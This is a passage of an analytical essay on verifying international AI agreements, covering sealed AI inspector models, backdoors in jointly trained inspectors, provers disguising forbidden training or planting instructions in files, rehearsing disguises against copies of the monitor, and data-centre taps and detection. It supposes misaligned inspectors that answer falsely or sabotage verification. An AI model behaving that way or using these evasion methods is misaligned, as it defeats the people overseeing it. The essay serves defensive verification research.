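In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) say they are the first to implement this kind of go-between. They ran three ordinary open language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in a trusted execution environment on commercial hardware. In one test, one party supplied a document containing secrets, such as names and places, and others asked questions about it in plain English. The models had to answer without revealing the secrets.

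Without further protection, two of the models revealed the secrets every time Duddu and He asked questions designed to extract them, and the third did so 59% of the time, counting paraphrases. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and added a second model that checked each answer and had it rewritten if necessary. This reduced the share of answers that leaked secrets to between 1% and 3%. The true figure may be higher, because they counted only the secrets that an automatic tool had marked beforehand.

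A leak in 1% of answers might be acceptable to a bank, but not to a government protecting its most advanced model. If an inspector model can answer in free text, a single answer could contain an entire encryption key. A fixed yes-or-no format would limit it to one bit per inspection, even if it tried to reveal more. To protect secrets, a treaty inspector should therefore rely on the format rather than on the model's discretion.

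Other parts of the design would be useful in a treaty. The time a model took revealed how long its answer was, so Duddu and He made it always produce the same number of tokens (word fragments). Their system also signs a record of which model ran on which inputs, and this added less than 0.2% to the computing time.

### Why not use a cryptographic proof?

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Its guarantee comes from mathematics, so neither side has to trust a model. However, the statement must describe an exactly specified computation, which rules out claims like "this training aims at autonomy."

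| What the verifier wants to know | Cryptographic methods | AI inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the weights that we tested in May? | Yes, by comparing fingerprints | Not needed |
| Did any recorded task exceed 100 steps? | Yes, if the records are complete | Not needed, because a simple program can count |
| Did the tasks teach the model to pursue long projects by itself? | No, unless somebody finds an exact definition | It can give a judgement, which may be wrong |

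Governments could replace the vague rule with an exact one, such as the limit of 100 steps, and ask for a proof that the model obeys it. But the proof would still be valid if a developer split a 300-step project into three 100-step tasks and let the model leave notes for itself between them. A language model that read the tasks and notes would have a good chance of recognising them as a single project, as a human inspector would.

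The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee. Shumailov and colleagues accept that nobody can fully prove such a system correct, partly because human language is too imprecise to translate every question into a mathematical function.

Cryptography can keep data hidden the whole time a language model is processing it, but this makes the model extremely slow. Duddu and He cite a system that needs about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, whereas sealed hardware slows a model down by less than 7%. Even a perfect proof that a model answered "no violation" would not show that the answer was right.

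Language models have the opposite weakness. Shumailov and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, a thousand random networks in which each point had one of three colours. The model had to say whether any two connected points had the same colour, which a few lines of code can check perfectly. It was right 35% of the time and recognised 14% of the correct colourings. Current models would surely do better, but there is no reason to use one for this, since even the old model was better at writing a program to do the check. An inspection should use programs for everything that can be counted and the language model only for questions that require judgement.

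### Who trains the inspector?

A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in a model during training that appears only in response to a certain trigger. If the prover trained the inspector alone, it could plant a backdoor that makes the inspector answer "no violation" whenever the files contain a certain innocent-looking phrase. Scher and Thiergart expect that joint design would let both countries trust the evaluations bot. But joint design also brings the rival's engineers into the project. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) names backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure as one of the risks of cooperation, although it concludes that verification may be one of the more suitable fields for it.

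The two countries would have to control the inspector's training, because examining the finished model would not be enough. AuditBench showed that an auditor often misses behaviour that a model has learned to hide. The countries could agree on the data and the code, and each could repeat randomly chosen parts of the training on its own computers to check that the results match. This would expose a secret change to the procedure, but not a few poisoned documents among the millions that both sides approved without reading.

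But the two sides may not have to build the inspector together, because the verifier fears missing a violation, while the prover fears leaks and false accusations. If the sealed computer keeps leaks small, the prover can tolerate a model it doesn't trust, and the verifier can build the inspector alone. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar tool for monitoring how a country uses its models. Country X writes a classifier, and country Y has to run it on everything its models read and write. Country Y can verify that the classifier sends back only "permitted" or "not permitted", but cannot see how it decides, which makes the classifier harder to evade.

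Such a classifier can miss most violations and still detect serious misuse, because serious misuse takes many queries. If it caught only 1% of forbidden queries and its errors were independent, it would have a 99% chance of catching at least one query from a project that needed 500 of them. An inspector that gives one verdict on a whole training run has only one chance to catch a violation.

Other governments would give little credence to a verdict from a secret AI inspector built by the accuser. The Open Skies treaty solved a similar problem for surveillance flights. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the observed country may inspect the aircraft before the flight to check that it carries only the agreed sensors, or may provide its own aircraft. However, an extra camera on an aircraft is much easier to find than a backdoor in an AI. A verifying country's own inspector might be enough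 to raise suspicion, but sanctions would need an inspector that more countries trust.

The states would also need a way to appeal the inspector's findings. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 training runs are illegal, and the inspector detects 80% of illegal runs and wrongly flags 1% of legal ones. It would flag about 12 runs, of which 10 would be legal. For their classifier, Scher and Thiergart suggest that a multinational committee, cut off from outside networks, could examine the flagged material. The committee would mostly read the secrets of innocent developers, but it would see about a dozen runs instead of a thousand. The prover would also have to keep its files after the sealed computer erases its copy, so that the committee can check them against the fingerprints.

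### The machine around the model

Even an honest inspector is useless if the chip it runs on leaks data. Duddu and He's defences do not cover most side channels, and they assume that all parties trust the chip's manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia. China would hardly accept an American chip as neutral. Scher and Thiergart worry that any company in the supply chain could have introduced a flaw. Both sides could check open processor designs, but these are much slower than the best AI chips.

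Harack thinks existing protected chips are probably good enough to start inspecting commercial models. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have shown how several organisations can inspect code together and then run it on their private data. But those partners wanted the demonstration to succeed, and Harack would not rely on the same chips to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. For state secrets, he proposes a highly secure neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a data centre would take one to six years. They think several layers of ordinary security might make up for chips that nobody fully trusts. For example, if no cable leaves the building and guards search everyone at the door, it is very hard to get data out through a flawed chip.

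### Files written to deceive

The prover writes the files that the inspector reads. A crude way to cheat would be to plant instructions for the model in them. A more careful prover would describe the forbidden project as something else, perhaps a test of customer service software, in every comment, file name and internal report. Scher and Thiergart say that models must get better at resisting manipulation before AI inspections can work.

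Joint development makes this problem worse because it gives the prover a copy of the inspector to practise on. Shumailov and colleagues give the same warning about open models. One defence is for the prover to publish the fingerprints of its files before the governments draw one inspector at random from several that they have trained differently. A disguise would then have to fool all of them to be sure of working. But models trained on similar text often make similar mistakes, so this defence might help less than hoped.

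Governments could also test how easily the inspector can be fooled by secretly preparing legal and illegal training runs and asking it to judge them. Three hundred correct verdicts in a row would suggest an error rate below about 1%. That estimate would apply only to methods of disguising illegal runs like those in the test, and a real cheater would look for a new method.

A stronger model would see through more disguises, but Scher and Thiergart point out that a model capable enough for a task may not be trustworthy enough to be given it. They also worry that a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, could sabotage the verification system it was meant to protect. Governments may therefore struggle to find an inspector that is both trustworthy and hard to fool.

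### Would an ordinary language model do?

Most of the protection against leaks comes from the sealed computer, the fixed answers and the erasure, none of which depend on whether the inspector is an agent. A language model that reads some files, says "yes" or "no" and then loses its memory has very little opportunity to act, even if it has learned to pursue goals elsewhere. An ordinary model would probably be good enough for reading logs and code, and such models already exist.

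The restrictions do not control which of the two answers the model gives. A model with goals could answer falsely to protect a project it favoured, and the sealed computer would still transmit that answer. If LawZero's predictor works as intended, it would not favour any project, and it would not assume that the prover's comments are true. Governments would still have to rule out backdoors introduced during its training.

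A predictor can also output a probability, but a more informative answer leaks more. A probability rounded to the nearest 10% has 11 possible values and carries up to 3.5 bits, so 1,000 inspections could reveal up to 3,500 bits. Alternatively, the sealed computer could compare the probability with a threshold and release only "yes" or "no". The governments would then have to agree on the threshold, and therefore on how many false accusations they would accept.

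The evaluations bot, by contrast, has to do much more than read. Scher and Thiergart want it to carry out red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour and adapting each attempt to the last. They say effective evaluations may also require repeated experiments and further training of the model, with direct access to its weights. A system that does all this by itself is an agent, and it would be working inside a rival's most sensitive model. If both systems had hidden goals, nobody outside would see what passed between them. A predictor would therefore matter more here. As in licensing, it could rank experiments for people to run, but those people would learn things that could have stayed secret if a bot had run the experiments.

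### Sending people instead

Most of this technology does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments can often make up for missing technology by granting more physical access. Without a reliable sealed computer, inspectors could read the code themselves while living on site with limited contact with their home country. If no one can build an evaluations bot, inspectors could watch the developer's own staff test the model. Interviews with engineers and protection for whistleblowers need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart consider both highly feasible within a year. Testimony from an engineer who knows that a "customer service test" is really a banned agent may be better evidence than anything inspectors could learn from reading the files.

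I would be a mistake, then, to say that a restriction on agents has to wait for an AI inspector.

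## Checking what a declared data centre is computing

An inspector who reads a developer's files also needs to know that the developer's chips ran what the files describe. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how two rival governments could check this by monitoring each other's declared data centres, meaning those whose existence and chips the monitored government has reported. The paper is a working draft that invites criticism, and nobody has built the whole system yet.

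Cankaya assumes that the prover is a government colluding with all its companies, that the verifier is another such alliance that wants to steal the prover's secrets, and that both have the best hackers in the world. Neither would trust a chip that the other had touched. Arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and never got beyond extremely simple chips. Cankaya therefore only requires the two governments to agree on simple optical parts, such as a splitter, which copies a light signal through fused strands of glass and which an inspector can check with a microscope.

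### One request, from the cable to the verdict

When a customer asks a model to fix a bug in a program, the request and the answer pass through the cable that connects the group of servers running the model to the outside world.

1. A network tap, a small device on the cable, copies everything that passes. It cannot tell a customer's request from any other data. It only computes a digital fingerprint of each batch of traffic.
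2. The verifier receives the fingerprints and nothing else, which commits the prover to its records without revealing them. The prover sees the same signal and recomputes the fingerprints, to make sure that the tap sends out nothing more.
3. The prover stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what it claims each batch contains.
4. Later, perhaps after several weeks, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random. The prover has to load the matching traffic into a sealed environment inside its own data centre, along with the model and the settings it used.
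5. Separate computers, which the prover, the verifier and a third party supply, compare the traffic with the fingerprints and run the model on the request again.
6. If the same answer comes out, software judges whether the work was allowed. It considers whether the chips were training a model or using one, whether the model is on an approved list, and whether the answer served a forbidden purpose.
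7. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, both governments receive the result in a format they chose in advance. When nothing is wrong, it may contain only the fingerprints that the verifier asked about.

If the stored traffic is missing or doesn't match its fingerprint, the prover fails the check. If the model gives a different answer the second time, or the computers' results differ, somebody has to investigate, because a technical fault could be the cause. The verifier could also program its computer to give a different result on purpose, since every mismatch reveals one bit of information about the secret data. The governments therefore have to agree on how many faults they will tolerate.

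The prover might try to get data past the tap, for instance by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to hold such leaks below about a kilobit per second than to stop them completely. At that speed, a model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, would take about 250 years to leak out. But the same leak could carry roughly 30 word fragments a second, enough to read the answers of a forbidden agent working inside. The taps would therefore be better at keeping a secretly trained model inside the data centre than at stopping its owner from using it.

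Much of the equipment already exists for other purposes. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) estimates that a demonstration version of the tap would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that verifying rules on data centres is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. However, after a workshop of about 40 people, Cankaya reported in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that the field was still tiny and short of money and skilled people.

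### Repeating the computation

Running a model twice on the same request can produce slightly different results, because chips round the numbers they add and the total therefore depends on the order of addition. For a run to be repeated exactly, the prover has to record the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among the chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated an exact repetition with a model of 4 billion parameters.

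Readers challenged this part in the comments below the online version, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. One critic argued that all the data centre's software has to behave identically each time, and that any update could break this. After some replies, the critic accepted that the problem was smaller than it had seemed for models in use, but not for training. Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so a verifier cannot easily repeat a few of them at random.

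Training is also harder to tap, because the chips in a training run exchange far more data with each other than they send outside. Cankaya expects the verifier would have to monitor the whole cluster as one unit or randomly sample the fast links inside it. The online discussion includes a suggestion to start by verifying models in use, and to audit finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. That may be sensible engineering, but a ban on agentic training would then depend for years on audits, which often miss behaviour that a developer has trained a model to hide.

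### Why agentic training looks like ordinary use

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to make a model better at long programming projects. The model receives a task, writes some code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, perhaps for hours. During this time the chips do the same work they would do if a paying customer had given the model the task. A program then scores the attempt, and other chips use the score to adjust the weights. If the attempts take up 90% of the computing and the adjustments 10%, someone who checked the chips at random would see what looked like customer work nine times out of ten.

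Pre-training is easier to recognise because the chips work together almost without pause. They process existing text and adjust the weights, and don't have to generate any answers.

Repeating the computation would expose most attempts to hide reinforcement learning on monitored chips. Each adjustment to the weights produces a new version of the model, whose answers usually can't be reproduced with the old weights. A developer that was training a model while claiming to serve customers with an approved one would therefore soon fail a check. Declaring every new version would reveal the training. If the rule is that only approved models may run, inspectors can check compliance by comparing the original and repeated results, without using a predictor.

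However, a developer could let an approved model make the attempts and use the records to train another model later at another site. Everything the declared data centre computed would then match the manifest, and only the purpose would break the rule. Cankaya considers using approved models for forbidden purposes the hardest violation to detect. Detecting the later training is a separate problem, especially if it took place in an undeclared facility.

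The content of the sessions might reveal their purpose. In training, a model often attempts the same task many times, with a program scoring each attempt and no customer waiting for the results. But developers also test finished models before release by giving them the same tasks many times and scoring the results. To distinguish training from testing, a human expert or even a perfect predictor may need information about how the scores were used, which a sample of the sessions may not contain.

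Agents already in use pose a similar difficulty. One of Cankaya's possible rules would make developers register their scaffolds as well as their models, which would close one of the gaps in licensing. The tap can also record a scaffold's requests. But if a customer runs the scaffold on its own computers, the verifier sees only the requests that reach the model and has to infer what else the scaffold is doing.

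### What an inspector agent would do

Cankaya proposes using "inspector agents" for questions of purpose. These are AI systems that read the opened records inside the sealed environment. He mentions three systems that already do something similar. In the first, Hausenloy and Li gave Anthropic's model Claude a record of chips' power use, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Claude had to determine whether the chips were training a model or using one, and how large the model was. It returned a verdict, its confidence and the measurements it relied on. The second, Anthropic's Clio, analyses how customers use Claude and shows employees only general summaries. It has caught coordinated misuse, but Anthropic deliberately keeps it from triggering automatic enforcement. In the third, Agentic Witnessing, a language model reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

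Most of this work consists of judging a statement on the basis of fixed records, so a predictor could do it. In the full procedure, the tasks might be divided like this:

| Task | What could do it |
|---|---|
| Compare the traffic with its fingerprints | A simple program |
| Repeat the computation | Ordinary AI chips, with a simple program to compare the results |
| Check whether the model is on the approved list | A simple program |
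| Judge what kind of job a set of measurements shows | A predictor |
| Judge whether a session served a forbidden purpose | A predictor |
| Choose which records to open first | A random draw |
| Follow up on a suspicious record | An agent, or people and a fixed program with a predictor's advice |
| Decide whether the prover broke the agreement | People |

An agent's main advantage, as in AuditBench, is that it can follow up on what it finds. If one session looked like a training attempt, an agent could search for other attempts at the same task, find the program that scored them, and trace where the scores went. A predictor would need a rule for this, such as "for every suspicious session, open the 50 most similar ones". The rule would sometimes select the wrong records, and a prover who knew it could plan around it. But the prover has reason to prefer the rule, because it limits what the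 inspector can look at.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers three ways to run such tests. Programs written in advance require their designers to foresee every case. Human auditors can adapt, but they learn secrets. AI agents can also adapt, and the verifier can wipe their memory, but it is unclear when they will be reliable enough. A predictor with fixed rules for opening records would be more flexible than a program but less flexible than an agent. It could understand a session that its designers had not foreseen, but somebody would still have to work out in advance which records it should read next.

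The verifier could also use better predictors to recheck old records. Because the prover keeps the traffic, the verifier can draw new samples from last year's fingerprints and examine them with this year's software, so a cheating prover would also have to evade detection by software that does not exist yet. Cankaya adds that the consequences still have to come in time to matter, and if the verifier finds a violation a year later, others may already have copied the finished model. The prover may also refuse to store its records for long because, as Daley notes, nobody knows what future software will find in them.

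### Power readings and other kinds of evidence

A verifier could get evidence of whether a chip is training a model or using one without reading any traffic. The two often leave different patterns in the chip's power consumption, and a program can learn to tell them apart. Hausenloy and Li built such a system, but Cankaya does not give its accuracy. Even high accuracy on ordinary jobs would not show how well the system works against a prover that shapes its power use to mislead.

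Even with a good score, most flagged jobs will be innocent if violations are rare, so a flag would not support an accusation. But the verifier could use the flags to decide which records to open first. A predictor could improve this choice by combining power readings with the manifest, the time of day and the developer's past behaviour.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats workload classification only as a supplement, because it is too coarse to check compliance with a ban on a particular kind of training. In agentic training, a classifier can correctly label the model's attempts as "use", based on what the chips are doing, and still not detect that the attempts are part of training.

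Power readings are more useful for finding secret extra work on chips. If a cluster uses more power than its declared jobs need, or the jobs run oddly slowly, the prover may be hiding other work. Cankaya's design similarly compares what the hardware could have produced with what it did produce. The verifier could also fill a server's memory with random data and ask for pieces of it back, to check that there's no room for anything else.

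*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification. If fully developed, each could provide separate evidence that a state is complying. Cankaya's network taps belong to the second layer.

| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | The most detailed view of what the chips compute | Current features are probably not secure enough |
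| Network taps | The verifier can add them to existing chips | The most thorough versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors that measure power and other physical signals | The verifier can add them to existing chips | They measure imprecisely |
| Whistleblower programmes | They need little new technology | They depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | They need little new technology | People may lie convincingly |
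| National intelligence services | They can work without the prover's help | Other countries cannot easily check their findings |

The features built into chips may be the hardest to improve. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost a verifier $120 billion. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current features for keeping data secret during a computation are also typically unsuitable for training or running the largest models.

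Many people could tell the verifier what a project is for. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. This source of information may disappear as AI systems take over more of the research, since a developer could then run a secret project with far fewer people.

The layers are most useful when they fail for different reasons. For example, being able to fake power readings does not help a prover control what its engineers say. If three layers each have a 50% chance of detecting a violation and fail independently, the chance that at least one detects it is 87.5%. But together the layers must cover every route to a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a sensible cheat will choose the least protected route, so perfect taps achieve little if the prover can do the same work in a hidden building.

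### How much detection is enough

The prover wants to break the agreement without anyone noticing. Cryptographers call this a covert adversary. An ordinary hacker can fail a thousand times and succeed on the next attempt, but a covert adversary may lose everything the first time somebody catches it. Cankaya takes the condition for deterrence from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell:

*P* × *C* > *G*

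*P* is the chance of detection, *C* is how much being caught would harm the prover, and *G* is what the prover expects to gain. This differs slightly from the earlier calculation with G and L because here a state that is caught keeps its gain. *C* also has to account for *r*, the chance of an effective response.

Suppose the gain from cheating is 10. To deter it, the penalty must exceed 1,000 if the chance of detection is 1%, 20 if it is 50%, and a little over 10 if it is 99%. Raising the chance of detection from 1% to 50% therefore reduces the necessary penalty fiftyfold, while raising it from 50% to 99% only cuts it by about half. Even a mediocre predictor could therefore be valuable where there was no check before.

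The verifier only has to open a small sample of records. Cankaya calculates that if 3,000 random checks find no violations, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the work broke the rules. The size of the data centre makes practically no difference to the number of checks needed, just as a pollster does not need a larger sample in a larger country.

Random sampling makes even very slow methods practical. A zero-knowledge proof that a model with 13 billion parameters computed one answer correctly takes about 13 minutes on one chip, which is too slow for checking every answer. Cankaya estimates that if a data centre with 200,000 chips set aside 100 of them to prove a random sample, a day without a failed proof would show with 95% confidence that violations affected at most 0.028% of answers. The method would work only for rules that can be stated exactly, and a much larger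 model would need more chips for the same assurance.

Cankaya's figures assume that a check always recognises a violation when it opens one. A predictor that judges purposes will miss some. Let *s* be the share of workloads that the verifier opens, *q* the chance that the predictor recognises a violation, and *k* the number of workloads that break the rules. The chance of detecting at least one of them is

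1 − (1 − *sq*)^*k*

If there are 10,000 violations, the verifier opens one workload in 1,000, and the predictor recognises half of the violations, the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^10,000, or about 99.3%. A perfect predictor would raise this only to 99.995%. With 1,000 violations, the chance falls to 39%, but a project that small may not matter much. Training a strong agent would probably take far more than 10,000 attempts.

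### When one disguise works every time

The formula assumes that the predictor's mistakes are independent, but a prover who presents training attempts as, say, routine product tests would do so in every session.

Suppose a disguise has a 50% chance of fooling the predictor completely and otherwise doesn't work at all. The predictor still recognises half of the violations on average, but the chance of catching the project falls to about 50%, because either every opened session looks innocent or nearly all of them expose the prover. Opening ten times as many sessions would not change this. The necessary penalty therefore doubles, from just over *G* to 2*G*.

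Cankaya notes that a state acting as the prover can secretly rehearse its attacks on a copy of the verification system, and will use only those that have worked reliably. If it also has a copy of the predictor to practise on, the chance of detection may be close to zero however many records the verifier opens.

More samples cannot solve this, so the verifier needs evidence that a false description of a session doesn't change, such as the weights that produced the session, the power it used, or what the engineers know. Keeping the predictor secret or using several different ones, as with the AI inspector, would also help, but neither is certain to work.

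If engineers can build the design, it could check a rule about approved models using ordinary programs. A predictor could make it practical to check rules about purpose, because people could not read 1,000 sessions a day without learning many secrets. But the 99.3% in the example depends on the assumption that no single disguise works every time.

### Ten false alarms a day

A predictor will also flag some innocent workloads. With 1,000 audits a day and a false alarm rate of 1%, it would flag about ten innocent workloads a day, or 3,650 a year. If the 10,000 forbidden workloads in the earlier example were spread over a year, the verifier would audit about ten of them and the predictor would flag about five. Only about one flag in 730 would identify a real violation.

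This greatly weakens the idea that a cheat only has to be caught once. The verifier has a 99.3% chance of flagging at least one violation, but it cannot yet tell which flag that is. In the online discussion of the system overview, one reader objected that inspector agents would produce so many false positives that a cheat could persuade the verifier to disregard the correct flags too. Another added that the cheat could keep its violations within the normal level of errors, which the verifier would get used to dismissing, and so would not need to avoid the samples.

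This objection holds for a small project. In a year with 3,650 expected false alarms, chance alone could easily add or subtract 60, so nobody would notice five more. A large project would be easier to detect. If 1% of all workloads broke the rules, the daily number of flags would rise from about 10 to 15. After ten days the verifier would have about 150 flags instead of 100, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The prover could still blame a new product or a software update, and either might really cause that many extra flags.

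Cankaya notes that a mismatch could come from cheating, from a cosmic ray that changed one bit, or from software that misjudged an unusual case. The threat of detection stops deterring cheating if the verifier accepts every excuse, and the agreement collapses if the verifier treats every fault as a violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken American claims about Iraqi weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

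He proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what its usual false alarms look like, and agreeing on a series of steps in which the prover discloses more each time. The steps should end by establishing either a technical error or deliberate cheating. Suppose each step clears 99% of the flagged innocent workloads and keeps 90% of the real violations. After one step, the year's flags would fall to about 37 innocent workloads and four or five real violations. After two, about four real violations would remain and, in most years, no innocent workloads.

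This would be an excellent result, but it requires the second check to be independent of the first. If all the checks use the same evidence, they might repeatedly flag an unusual but permitted research project or miss a well-disguised violation. Later checks should use different evidence, such as a wider set of records, the power readings for the same hours, or an interview with the engineer in charge.

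The first steps could take place inside the sealed environment, so that checking the ten innocent workloads a day would not expose anybody's secrets. A predictor that gives calibrated probabilities would help more than a classifier that only labels sessions "suspicious", because the verifier could start with the few sessions at 90% and leave those at 5% for later. Because the prover has already committed to its records, a verifier who suspects something can also ask for the traffic behind the next fingerprint, which is a much smaller demand than sending inspectors into a building.

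Cankaya leaves open what steps an investigation should involve, which he considers partly a political question, and asks his readers how to settle attribution in a way that satisfies both sides. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a sequence for ambiguous cases. The verifier could ask for clarification, investigate one point, demand more intrusive checks in a narrow area, demand that certain clusters pause temporarily, and finally impose partial penalties. A temporary pause seems especially useful because it stops a possible violation while the investigation continues. However, it is expensive for an innocent developer, so the verifier would need strong evidence before demanding one.

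### Whose violation was it?

Proof that a data centre broke the rules may not show who was responsible. A customer may have rented the chips and lied to the owner, or a company may have deceived its own government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring data centre owners and governments to report violations. An owner can usually notice a violation on its own chips before a foreign verifier does, and a government can usually notice one on its territory. If they report it promptly, they were probably not involved. If they should have noticed it and didn't report it, the verifier can treat that as evidence against them.

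A predictor could use contracts, access logs and the size of the job to estimate how likely it is that the owner knew about a violation. The estimate would be weakest for small violations, because an owner could honestly have missed something that the verifier's own predictor found only by chance.

A violation might also happen without anyone ordering it. A reader of the system overview pointed out that the design considers two hostile alliances of people, but not a developer who follows the rules while its model does not. The model's traffic would match its fingerprints, and the computation would repeat perfectly. The threat of penalties might not deter such a model, because its goals may not depend on what happens after it is caught. But the developer would have good reason to open all of its records to the predictor, instead of one in 1,000.

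## Finding undeclared chips and secret training projects

A government that wants to train a forbidden agent can avoid every check on its declared data centres by using chips it never declared. The verifier has to find those chips. If an agreement requires governments to declare every large collection of AI chips, an undeclared one breaks the rules whatever it is for, so the verifier doesn't have to work out what the chips are computing. A predictor would only have to estimate the probability that the chips are there.

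*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the control of AI chips into three problems: monitoring chips in declared facilities, making sure new chips go to those facilities, and finding chips already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations come to need fewer chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five sources of evidence that a government can use without the suspect's permission: images from satellites and aircraft, electricity use, customs records, financial records and whistleblowers. The paper calls these methods "national technical means", a term from arms control.

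### What a satellite can see

Large AI data centres are easy to recognise from above. The research organisation Epoch AI identifies them by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, as its *Methodology* explains. It also uses AI tools to search permits and other documents for exact addresses. Thermal images can show whether a data centre is running. SynMax, a company that sells such monitoring, describes a 50-megawatt unit in *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*. The unit's cooling equipment was already on the roof, but the whole roof was cold, so the unit was not yet in use.

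Smaller data centres are much harder to recognise. Joshua Clymer built a classifier in 2025 that looks for data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Koopmanschap and Barten explain the result by the cooling equipment that each size of data centre needs:

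| H100 chips | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

A data centre with 10,000 chips fits in about 2,000 square metres, and few ordinary buildings of that size have cooling towers. A data centre with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

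Clymer's result comes from one small study of data centres that nobody was trying to hide. Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than finding it. Epoch AI usually starts its searches from news, rumours or existing databases, and it warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that it will miss some obscure sites. Many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing power.

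A verifier could run a classifier on every large building in a country, but false alarms would be a problem. Suppose there are a million such buildings, ten of them hide AI chips, and the classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. Even if it finds all ten, about 99% of the flagged buildings will be false alarms. A predictor could shorten the list by comparing each building's cooling equipment with its size, its owner's business and its construction permits.

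The predictor would have few examples of disguised data centres to learn from. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025), which maps the world's solar farms and wind turbines from satellite images, explains that such maps require large labelled datasets and a lot of work to remove false positives. Disguised data centres would probably be harder to map, because solar farms are numerous and nobody disguises them.

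The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check what states have reported about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. Wasil and colleagues suggest that machine-learning methods from nuclear non-proliferation could help find data centres, but they give no figures for how accurate these methods are.

A state could also put its data centre underground or pump the heat into a lake or the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the extreme case of training a model on 100,000 H100s on the seabed. The water would disperse the heat, so thermal images would probably reveal nothing unless the water was shallow and calm. But only about 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables, and commercial ships carry transponders that report their positions. The chips would also need constant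 repairs. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, training was interrupted about every three hours. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would more likely choose an underground site or a disguised building on land.

### Power, shipments and money

A data centre uses about the same amount of electricity day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores and many factories also have constant loads, so a predictor with access to grid records could look for constant loads that the owner's declared business doesn't explain. This works best for large sites, because millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much power as a data centre with 100 chips. A state can also evade this search by putting the chips inside a power station, so that their electricity never passes through the public grid.

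A verifier can learn much more from electricity use once it knows where to put a meter. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a detector that looks for the regular pattern of training steps in a data centre's power use. It caught most long training runs within a day, even though they were mixed with permitted work and the developer tried to disguise them. Metering a suspicious building's power could be a less intrusive first step than letting inspectors in.

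Customs records show where chips and other equipment go. A predictor could estimate how many AI chips a region's known data centres need and flag imports that far exceed this number. Financial records can reveal who paid. Wasil and colleagues mention a bank's report of suspicious transactions that led American investigators to an international bribery scheme and the seizure of over $100 million. A predictor could use financial records to estimate how likely it is that several apparently unrelated companies are buying chips for the same customer. But smugglers avoid or falsify customs records, and a state that can make its own chips doesn't have to import any.

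*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests watching the black market as well, including the businesses that repair AI chips. This seems promising because the owner of a large hidden cluster will regularly need spare parts.

### People who know

A secret project needs researchers, electricians, cooling technicians and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes anonymous channels for whistleblowers, large rewards, and asylum for their families. The proposal is based on an American programme for reporting financial fraud, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

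Scher thinks perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide could contribute to the most advanced AI research, few enough for intelligence agencies to notice unusual movements among them. A predictor might flag twenty specialists in reinforcement learning who all left their jobs and stopped publishing within a few months. They could have joined a secret project, or a start-up that values its trade secrets. Verifiers could then interview them or their former colleagues. Tracking so many people's careers would seriously invade their privacy, though, and almost all of them would be innocent.

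When a whistleblower comes forward, a predictor could check the story against shipping records, power records and satellite images. This would help expose lies, including those told by a rival government to provoke a pointless inspection. But a predictor cannot persuade a frightened engineer to talk, which depends on whether the engineer trusts the people offering protection.

### Combining weak clues

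None of these clues proves much alone. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain factory hides a secret training project, and then learns three things (the numbers are invented):

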